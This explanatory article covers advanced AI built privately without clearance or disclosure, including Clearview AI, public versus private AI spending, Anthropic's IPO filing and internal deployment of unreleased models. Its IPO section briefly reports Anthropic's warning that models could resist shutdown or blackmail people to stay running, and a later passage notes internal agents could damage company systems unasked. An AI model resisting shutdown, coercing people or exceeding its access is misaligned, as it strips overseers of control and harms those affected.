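# Advanced AI and robotics built with private money, without official clearance or public disclosure

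## What makes a capability private, undisclosed or uncleared

Private companies now build most of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the robots, drones and brain implants through which AI acts on the physical world. They pay for the work with investors' money or their own revenue. In most countries they can train an AI model without a licence, and they often use a new model internally for months before the public hears of it. But some privately built machines face strict rules from the start. In the United States, for example, a company cannot lawfully put an experimental implant into a person's brain until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the trial.

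The subject has no settled name. AI governance researchers study one part of it as "internal deployment". The phrase "hidden frontier" comes from *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers about models that companies keep to themselves. Journalists tend to write of "secret" or "unregulated" AI, but both words blur together funding, ownership, legal status and publicity, which vary independently.

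### Training, weights and computing power

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a fragment averaging about three-quarters of an English word), measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large model trains on trillions of tokens this way. Developers then train it further on worked examples, human ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check.

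All this takes computing power, or "compute", which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six operations multiplied by the number of weights and the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A specialised AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 475 years to do this, and ten thousand of them wired together would need about 17 days.

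The result is a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in this example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it has the model's abilities, so a model is easier to copy or hide than to make. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what a training run inside it produced. In August 2025, AI Frontiers estimated that a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion, and argued that a foreign state might prefer stealing a finished model to training its own.

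Costs on that scale are the main reason a few companies lead. They can buy tens of thousands of chips and hire the few people who have run training at this size, and revenue from one model helps pay for the next. Their existing models also write part of the code for their successors.

A frontier capability is an ability that matches or exceeds the best publicly known for systems of its kind. A face-search tool or a brain implant can therefore have one, just as a chatbot can. If a company secretly builds something better, the publicly known best stays the same, and outsiders can establish only later that the company was ahead.

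### Four questions to ask of any system

The money for a capability may come from venture investors, a founder's fortune, a company's sales, a government contract or a mixture of these. A privately financed system can still depend on public money later if its customers are police forces or armies.

Control means the power to run, change, copy or switch off a system. For an AI model, whoever holds the weights has most of that power. Those who pay for a system often don't control it. For example, a ministry that buys a subscription to a model pays for it but doesn't hold the weights.

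Clearance here means permission that an authority must give before anyone may test, sell or use a system. It does not mean a security clearance, which permits a person to see state secrets. "Uncleared" can describe a device whose maker needed approval and did not get it, or a system that no authority had the power to approve or refuse. Most AI models are uncleared in the second sense, but their developers may still have to obey privacy, product liability, export and fraud law.

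Disclosure means telling someone outside the developer that a system exists and what it can do, either publicly or in confidence to a government. Once a product is on sale, much of this information comes out without the company's help. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors as the channels. A system that stays inside the company produces none of these, so regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must send the FDA their trial protocols before testing begins.

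### Undisclosed, unreleased and restricted-release models

An undisclosed model is a trained model whose existence or abilities are unknown outside the developer. An unreleased model is one that outsiders know about but the public cannot use. In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to a few chosen outside partners.

A single model can pass through several of these conditions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model was undisclosed until OpenAI announced the result, after which it was disclosed but still unreleased. AI Frontiers noted that August that the public would wait months for it.

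A model can be private, undisclosed or uncleared whether or not anyone is using it. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and they distinguish this from development, when the tool does not yet work. An undisclosed model may be used daily to write software or analyse customers' data, or it may be a failed experiment stored on a disk. Outsiders rarely learn how many internal models a company has. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access in July 2025 to at least 52 internal language models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, far more than the handful it had advertised.

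### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, runs a search engine for faces. It is the best-documented case of a privately built capability that government employees used before the public knew of it, and it predates ChatGPT. Judge Hamilton (2026) described how it works in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a US federal appeals court ruling. The company's software scrapes photographs from public websites, including social media, and an AI model converts each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers that captures its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns the other pictures of that person in its database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, and often their friends, politics and religion.

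Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to Mayor Rudy Giuliani of New York, founded Clearview AI in 2017. Charles C. Johnson, a political activist, told the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation, that he regards himself as a co-founder, but Ton-That denies it. The SPLC's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022) reports that the company raised its first $1 million in July 2018, a figure taken from the New York Times, and that its backers included the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and David Scalzo and the investor Hal Lambert. Business Insider named a small private equity firm, Kirenaga Partners, as another early investor.

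Clearview's early funding came to about $8.4 million, less than one per cent of the cost of a frontier training run in 2025. It got ahead by collecting more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites, typically in breach of their terms of service, and by building a product that larger companies had declined to build. Google's chairman said in 2011 that face search was the one technology his company had held back, because people could use it "in a very bad way". Kashmir Hill recalled that remark in the New York Times report that exposed Clearview on 18 January 2020, and judged that the system went far beyond anything the US government or the Silicon Valley giants had built. The blog Pixel Envy's *An Investigation Into Clearview AI, a Highly Accurate Facial Recognition Company* reproduces her report at length.

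That judgment is sound for the size and reach of the database, but there was much less evidence for the tool's accuracy. During 2020 Clearview claimed accuracy rates between 98.6 and 100 per cent, all from tests by people connected with the company. Adrian Williams, a police chief in North Carolina, told BuzzFeed News that he had tried the tool on photographs of himself and people he knew and got no useful matches. The first outside test came in October 2021, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ranked Clearview's algorithm in the top ten of about 300 at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. At that time Clearview did not enter the institute's test of finding an unknown face in a large collection, which is what its product is sold to do. In March 2026 news outlets reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had relied on a mistaken Clearview match to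 arrest a Tennessee woman who had never been to the state.

Before January 2020, quite a lot of people knew about Clearview, including some in government, but mostly not the people whose job was to supervise such tools. Prospective investors had the app on their phones, and one of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, tried it in a shop to spot thieves. The company told Hill that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it within a year, but would not supply a list. It had recruited many of them by offering free trials to individual officers, so a force could be using Clearview without its leadership having decided to. In New Zealand, neither the officers' supervisors nor the Privacy Commissioner knew of the trial there. Federal and state officers told Hill that they had only limited knowledge of how the tool worked or who was behind it.

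The company hid from everyone else. Hill found that its website listed a false office address and that its only employee on LinkedIn did not exist. Nobody returned her calls, and she later learned that the company was watching for police officers who ran her photograph through the app.

More came out within weeks, again not by Clearview's choice. The company confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its entire client list. Fortune described 2,200 law enforcement agencies on the list, but BuzzFeed, which obtained it, counted 2,200 organisations of all kinds in 27 countries. They included Walmart and the National Basketball Association, although Clearview had claimed to sell only to law enforcement. Apple then disabled Clearview's iPhone app, which the company had distributed under a programme meant for companies' own staff.

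#### Which law applied

No US authority had to approve the system before police used it. San Francisco and some other cities had barred their police from using face recognition, but those rules did not apply to the vendor. The strongest American law was the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of Illinois, which requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects the geometry of their faces. It does not require an official's approval. Legal grounds were weaker elsewhere in the country. Hamilton agreed with the trial court that the claims under California, New York and Virginia law were "novel and untested", since none of those laws specifically addressed biometric data.

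The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI under BIPA in May 2020 and settled two years later. A permanent injunction now bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview called the settlement a victory. It admitted no liability, paid $250,000 towards the other side's legal fees, and kept its government business, apart from a temporary promise not to serve police in Illinois. The injunction cut off most private customers but still allowed Clearview to serve public agencies, which had been the main users.

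Clearview was too short of money to pay large damages in a set of class actions, so in 2023 the lawyers agreed on a payment worth 23 per cent of the company, due if Clearview went public or changed hands. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* reported estimates of about $51.75 million for the stake. The deal did not limit what Clearview could do, and it gave the people whose faces were in the database a financial interest in the company's growth. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the payment, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of this settlement because nobody had represented the one-share group when the lawyers divided the money. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with the absence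 of an injunction.

European law is stricter, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats biometric data used for identification as a special category that companies may process only on narrow grounds. Regulators have had difficulty applying it to foreign companies. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in September 2024 for building what it called an illegal database. Britain's Information Commissioner had already fined the company more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned both the fine and the order in October 2023, finding that Clearview was outside the regulator's jurisdiction because its clients were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal restored jurisdiction in October 2025, and Clearview appealed.

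The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. The GDPR covers a company with no office in the territory if it monitors the behaviour of people there, so much of the case depends on what "monitor" means. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and argues that a deletion order could end its business. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replies that serving foreign police does not exempt the company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

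Exposure and litigation have limited where Clearview sells its service and to whom. The company no longer offers it in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. But its database has kept growing, by the company's own figures, from three billion images in 2020 to more than 20 billion in 2022 and more than 70 billion in 2026. In September 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with Clearview worth up to $9.2 million. Legislation on police use has come slowly. The British government announced only in late 2026 that it intends to create a statutory framework for police face recognition, with an independent oversight body, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

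### Five cases compared

Clearview combined private money, secrecy and the absence of any clearance, but other cases have some of these features without the others.

| Case | Who paid | Who controls it | Did an authority have to permit it? | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory with no product | Private investors | The company | No | The public knows of the company, but not what it has built |
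| Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company | Private investors, including Musk | The company | Yes: the FDA, before the first human trial | The FDA in detail; the public through company announcements |
| The military drone venture of Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Largely Schmidt himself | Schmidt's companies | Not to design the drones; governments control export and military use | A small circle at first; the public since press reports in 2024 |
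| Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic | Private investors and customers | Anthropic | No | The public knows it exists; only chosen partners could use it |
| The F-117 stealth aircraft before 1988, a classified US programme | Taxpayers | The US Air Force | Yes, within the government | Officials and contractors with a security clearance |

Neuralink is privately funded, but its trials are public knowledge and needed official permission. The state funded and authorised the F-117, but the aircraft flew for seven years before the Air Force acknowledged it. Anthropic needed no clearance for Claude Mythos Preview but still announced the model. Publicly funded work can also go ahead without clearance. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, an open language model, on a state-owned supercomputer and published it in 2025 without needing a licence. Safe Superintelligence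 is the hardest to classify because it has not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether it has a frontier capability.

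## How private money outgrew public research programmes

Governments were usually the first to fund earlier strategic technologies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives nuclear energy as an example. European academics had the first ideas, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed companies to run power plants. With AI, companies lead while people are still finding out what the technology can do and how it might cause harm.

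### What governments and companies spend

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, urged the US government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the fiscal 2025 figure at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that year's target. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

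In the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), programmes devoted to AI and the AI share of other computing research add up to about $3.34 billion for fiscal 2025, excluding the defence department. Anthropic alone spent more than twice as much, $7.3 billion, on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The largest federal funder was the National Institutes of Health, with about $1.26 billion, so a good part of the public money went to medical research and not to general-purpose models. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for about $2.2 billion, a third less, but Congress does not have to follow such a request, and agencies often spend more on computing research than the president proposed.

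Defence spending on AI is harder to measure. The same official tables show about $855 million of AI research at the defence department in fiscal 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence belongs to the research programme but does not appear in its spending tables. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts, dated from September 2023 to March 2026, with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Those contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, and the defence department accounted for 98.9 per cent of that value.

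That $91.8 billion is the most that agencies could spend if they placed every order the contracts allow. They had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion, about eight per cent of that amount. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and agencies may never place some of those orders. The keyword search also misses AI work that a contract describes in other words, and it counts the full value of contracts in which AI may be only one part.

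The largest figures are for capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. Most of this money goes to land, buildings, power equipment and chips rather than research. The companies use these assets for years, partly to train models but also to serve paying customers and run ordinary cloud services. Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

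The $109 billion for private investment measures the money that investors put into AI companies, whatever the companies later do with it. Adding it to capital spending would count some dollars twice, for example when a developer uses investors' money to pay Amazon for computing and Amazon uses that income to buy more chips. The federal research figure has no such overlap, but it leaves out what agencies spend on finished AI products.

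An exact ratio of private to public spending would therefore mean little, but private spending is clearly larger, because the gap is far wider than any of these corrections. If only a tenth of the private investment in 2024 had gone to research, that share would still have been more than three times the federal non-defence budget.

### Do companies outspend military research?

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI. They consider it plausible that private spending on developing and scaling advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of "nearly every country in the world". Segal quotes the sentence in *The AI Balance of Power* as evidence of how far the private sector now dominates.

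According to the paper, the United States spent about $78.1 billion on defence research in 2016, over seven times as much as all other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The others therefore spent about $11 billion at most. Many of them have rearmed since, but even if their combined total had grown fivefold, it would be only about half of US private AI investment in 2024. Anthropic's operating costs alone came to about $12.7 billion in 2025, going by the revenue and operating loss in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, though part of that went on serving customers.

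The claim is weaker for the United States and China, the two largest military powers. The US defence department was due to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, more than the $109 billion of private investment the year before. Private spending is larger only if it includes data centres, and that means comparing buildings and chips with research. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is rough and that public reports rarely separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running it commercially. China is not an OECD member, so the 2016 comparison leaves it out. "Nearly every country" is justified if it means every OECD country except the United States, but the paper does not establish it for China.

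The military value a government gets from this spending is a separate matter. The same authors infer that governments will gain a tool that speeds up science, built through an effort comparable in scale to their own defence research. But they will get it only if the companies sell it to them on terms both sides accept.

### Who owns the computing power

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal. These figures don't show who owns the clusters, but spending suggests that a handful of companies hold much of the American share. Federal agencies expected to spend about $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 on high-capability computing systems and their applications for all of science, from weather to nuclear physics. The four big technology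 firms spent more than that every two days, on average, counting all their capital spending.

The companies that train frontier models often don't own the machines they use. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, shows the scale of its commitments to outside providers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces figures from the Wall Street Journal: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and up to $86 billion to the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a further commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), a direct competitor. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all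 for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

Anthropic holds the weights of its models, but other companies own much of the hardware that runs them. Two of them, Google and Amazon, are also shareholders in Anthropic and resell its models, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the big cloud providers could favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A provider of this kind can see how much electricity and computing a customer uses, but it cannot tell from this what a new model can do. It also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a customer that owes it $110 billion.

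### The checks that come with public money

A US agency cannot spend money until Congress appropriates it. Each year the agency has to justify its request to committees, which can cut it or attach conditions. The law also requires the executive branch to publish the AI research tables cited above, although the fiscal 2026 edition appeared a year after the president sent his budget to Congress. When a programme is classified, as the F-117 once was, selected members of Congress still see the details.

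In the next stage, procurement, the agency specifies what it needs, normally invites competing bids, and signs a contract that can set terms for price, security and use. Denford and colleagues found that open competition was the most common route in the AI contracts they examined, but a significant number had no competition. They suggest that officials in these cases thought only one firm could do the work. An agency that sees only one possible supplier has little bargaining power when it asks for information or stricter terms.

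The agency can then test what it has bought and refuse a product that falls short. For the largest US weapons programmes, an office independent of the programme's managers oversees trials under realistic conditions before full production begins. Each department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can also examine the records and publish their findings. Some records are poor. The defence department, for example, failed every department-wide audit of its accounts from 2018 to 2025.

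Budget lines, tenders and acceptance tests exist mainly to prevent waste and fraud. They slow projects down, but they also ensure that several people outside a project learn that it exists. They apply only when there is a purchase. Clearview AI gave police forces free trials, so supervisors could not have come across the tool through any of these steps. A company that builds a weapon at its own expense also avoids them until it has a customer.

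### The checks that come with private money

Private investors expect a return on their money. A company's directors can question its managers, dismiss the chief executive and stop a project, but in a company that its founders control, the founders usually choose most of the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. Under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue to enforce that duty.

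Investors can ask for almost any information before they invest, and large ones usually negotiate a right to regular accounts. They generally promise to keep what they learn confidential. They ask about returns, and a secret lead over competitors is good for returns. Clearview AI's prospective backers knew about its app, but their knowledge did not expose the company.

Some AI investors are also suppliers to the companies they fund. CNAS warns that this "circular financing", in which suppliers fund their own customers, may further concentrate the AI market. When Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, it placed a further $26 billion worth privately with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so they earn more when Anthropic trains more.

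Customers and insurers can do better, at least in principle. A bank that buys an AI system will ask how it behaves, since the bank would pay for its mistakes. The think tank CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers, who know less about what they are buying. An insurer can charge more for a badly tested model or refuse to cover it. But CNAS considers AI insurance a market that has yet to emerge, and it wants legislation to settle who is liable when a model causes harm. Customers and insurers have little information about models that a company uses only for its own work, and the discussion paper recommends requiring companies to tell the government about the most serious risks of such use.

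A private company that raises money from investors without a public offering typically files a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The form is a few pages long and gives the company's name and address, its directors and executives, the amount it wants to raise and the amount raised so far. It does not include financial statements or a description of what the company is building. A company can disclose this little for years, roughly until it has 2,000 shareholders of record.

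### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic left that category in 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of Form S-1, the registration statement for a public sale of shares. The SEC could read and question the draft before Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. A company cannot sell the shares until the statement takes effect (The Paypers, *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*).

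The SEC's review is a kind of clearance, but it covers the sale of shares and not the technology. SEC staff check whether the company has told investors what the rules require, not whether its shares are a good buy or its models are safe. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering and began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the sum a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

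Anthropic's prospectus disclosed much that outsiders had previously known only from leaks, if at all. Revenue had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held most of it in cash and short-term investments. It had spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate how much training a company can afford, and so possibly to detect undisclosed work.

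The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep themselves running. Anthropic also warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them properly.

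Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's prospectus was. Mills called its warnings some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. After a close reading, thezvi thought Anthropic had played the danger down quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting most problems of control as ordinary ones. Both descriptions can be right. Companies use a prospectus to protect themselves from investors who later say that nobody warned them, so it is safest for their lawyers to mention every possible harm, and they don't have to say which ones are likely.

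Securities disclosure rules cover what a reasonable investor would want to know. Harm to other people matters mainly when it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. No item on Form S-1 requires a company to list its unreleased models or the results of their safety tests. A listed company could therefore keep a frontier capability secret for some time without breaking the disclosure rules, as long as it did not mislead investors about anything important to them.

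Now that it is listed, Anthropic must publish accounts every quarter and report certain major events within days, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Listing also makes the public benefit duty much easier to enforce. Shareholders who sue to enforce it in an unlisted Delaware company must together own at least two per cent of the company, which for Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion at its offer price. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

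The new shareholders did not get control. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, according to The Tech Portal. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. On the first day of trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The voting structure makes it easier for him to keep that promise if shareholders want faster releases, but it would equally protect the founders from shareholders who wanted more caution.

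Disclosure through prospectuses is also patchy, because companies choose when to list. OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to list so it could see how the market received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. Safe Superintelligence may never file a prospectus.

### How much public money is still involved

CSIS objects to treating public and private research as rivals. It argues that public money pays for early ideas whose benefits no single company could keep for itself, and that companies then turn those ideas into products. Federal agencies supported AI experiments from the 1950s onwards, and later supported much of the work on neural networks, computer vision and language processing that today's companies build on. Research grants also paid to train many of the people those companies now employ.

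Governments also buy AI services, the US government subsidises chip factories, and many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In China the line between public and private is even less clear. Segal writes that the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards the government's goals, though their interests do not always coincide. Hardly any frontier developer has worked wholly independently of government, so "built with private money" is a matter of degree.

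US agencies obligated $7.2 billion to AI contracts over two and a half years, less than half of the $17.0 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. The company could also do without its largest public customer. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary labelled it a supply chain risk. Denford and colleagues judged in May that this had effectively ended its work for the whole federal government. Its revenue rose 47 per cent in the following quarter.

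For oversight, the kind of public money matters more than the amount. A current contract gives the government any rights to test, inspect and restrict that are written into it. A tax exemption usually comes with conditions about jobs and construction, not about AI models. A grant that paid for a researcher's doctorate twenty years ago gives officials no right to ask what she is building now.

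## AI models used inside companies before the public knows

The people who build a new AI model are nearly always the first to use it. Companies use it for their own software and research while they prepare it for customers. During this internal deployment, the model may be better than anything on sale, and few of the legal duties that come with a sale apply.

### From the end of training to release

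The main training run of a language model produces a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives. Engineers have not yet trained it to refuse any requests. Few people beyond the training team and senior managers know how well it scores. The safeguards at this point are passwords, closed networks and limits on who can copy the weights.

Developers then train the model further until it can follow instructions, write software and operate other programs. Other staff start using early versions before this training ends, so the model is soon widely known within the company but not to the public. *Under the Radar*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, asserts that employees typically get unrestricted access to such models. Companies probably vary more than that, since they can log what staff ask, limit a model to certain teams,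 or use a second model to detect misuse.

Preparing the model for the public takes weeks more, according to the institute. Engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, find cheaper ways to run it and improve it at common tasks. They often add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. A few outsiders may see the model at this stage if they promise to keep it confidential. OpenAI had outside experts rate its reasoning model o3 before releasing it. Under a voluntary US arrangement of June 2026, government agencies can test some models for up to 30 days before partners get them.

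Some models next go to a restricted release. The public usually learns that the model exists but has to rely on the developer and its partners to describe what it can do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, gives vetted security teams a model before everyone else. The safeguards are mainly identity checks, contracts and monitoring, because a team that looks for software flaws needs a model that will discuss them.

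Models released to the general public come with the full set of refusals and classifiers, and some are also less capable than the version available to a smaller group. Anthropic's public Fable 5, for example, is a version of its Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, so only a smaller group had the strongest version even after Fable 5's release.

### Why staff get fewer refusals and more access

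Models used inside a company can have fewer safeguards than public ones, partly because staff start using them before safety training is finished. Testers also need a version that does not refuse. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it is able to. Refusals also interfere with legitimate work, and a company may see less need for them when the users are employees it can identify.

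Internal models can also have more access to company systems than public ones. A customer may see only a chat window, but an AI agent that helps build models needs the company's code and permission to run experiments on its chips. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that internal models increasingly had access to codebases and training infrastructure, and that Google's engineers used a coding assistant trained on the company's private data. An employee can get dangerous help from a model that refuses less by asking for it, but a model with wider access can damage the company's systems, or its next model, without anyone asking.

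Companies also have a commercial reason to delay releasing a model. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner while competitors cannot buy access to it.

### How long the release lag is

The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to the public. The most specific published figure comes from the America First Policy Institute, which puts undisclosed models at leading companies "about two months ahead of the public frontier" in early 2026. The paper's text gives no source for the figure and no list of models, dates or test scores to support it. The figure also describes a lead in ability, which can differ from the release lag for any one model.

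In November 2026, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists when several unreleased models covered in that assessment finished training.

| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
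|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced in December 2024 | Released in April 2025 | About four months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Announced in July 2025 | Still unreleased on 28 August 2025 | Over five weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Finished training in July 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Over three months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Finished training in August or September 2026 | Still unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Over one month |

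None of these intervals begins with first internal use, because the companies did not publish that date. OpenAI's staff had o3 before the company announced it, so the lag between internal use and public release was longer than four months. But customers could use a version of o3 from February 2025 in OpenAI's Deep Research tool. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 in December, said OpenAI had confirmed that the public version released in April was a different model, tuned for use in products.

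The other three rows give only minimum waiting times. The olympiad model may never get a clear release date, because OpenAI can put the same mathematical ability into a later product under another name. A company may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run or not very good. METR's data included a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released.

A typical lead of two months is therefore plausible for early 2026, but the evidence is thin, and the best-documented cases ran longer. The institute expects the lead to grow because restricted releases now add a step before general access. The four known cases are too few to show whether it has grown, and they include only what companies happened to reveal.

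### What a few months are worth

METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. The usual figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that this length was about two hours for GPT-5 and had been doubling roughly every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

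Suppose the length doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it has grown from a starting value *H*₀ to

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

If a company uses each model internally for *L* months before releasing it, its staff have today what the public will have in *L* months. Dividing the internal length by the public one cancels both the starting value and the date:

*H*(*t* + *L*) / *H*(*t*) = 2^(*L*/*D*).

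With a doubling time of four months, a lag of two months gives a lead of 2^0.5, or about 1.4 times, and a lag of six months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. If the public's best model could do ten-hour tasks, the internal one could do tasks of about 14 hours with the shorter lag and 28 hours with the longer one. A fixed delay gives a bigger lead when progress is faster, so with the older doubling time of seven months, the same lags would give leads of only 1.2 and 1.8 times.

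The formula treats progress as a smooth curve, but models arrive in steps. A company's lead over the public may be large the day before a release and nearly gone the day after. Its lead over competitors may be small throughout, because they have unreleased models too. The ratio covers only the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can finish half the time. It does not measure how often the model fails at work that needs near-perfect reliability, how much it knows about biology, how many copies the company can afford to run, or how much harm it could do.

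### What mathematics revealed about unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and The Next Web's report on it, the same model produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI claimed in September. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

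Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled in November that the company had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After one upgrade, staff noticed answers to long-standing questions appearing one after another in a single Slack thread, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

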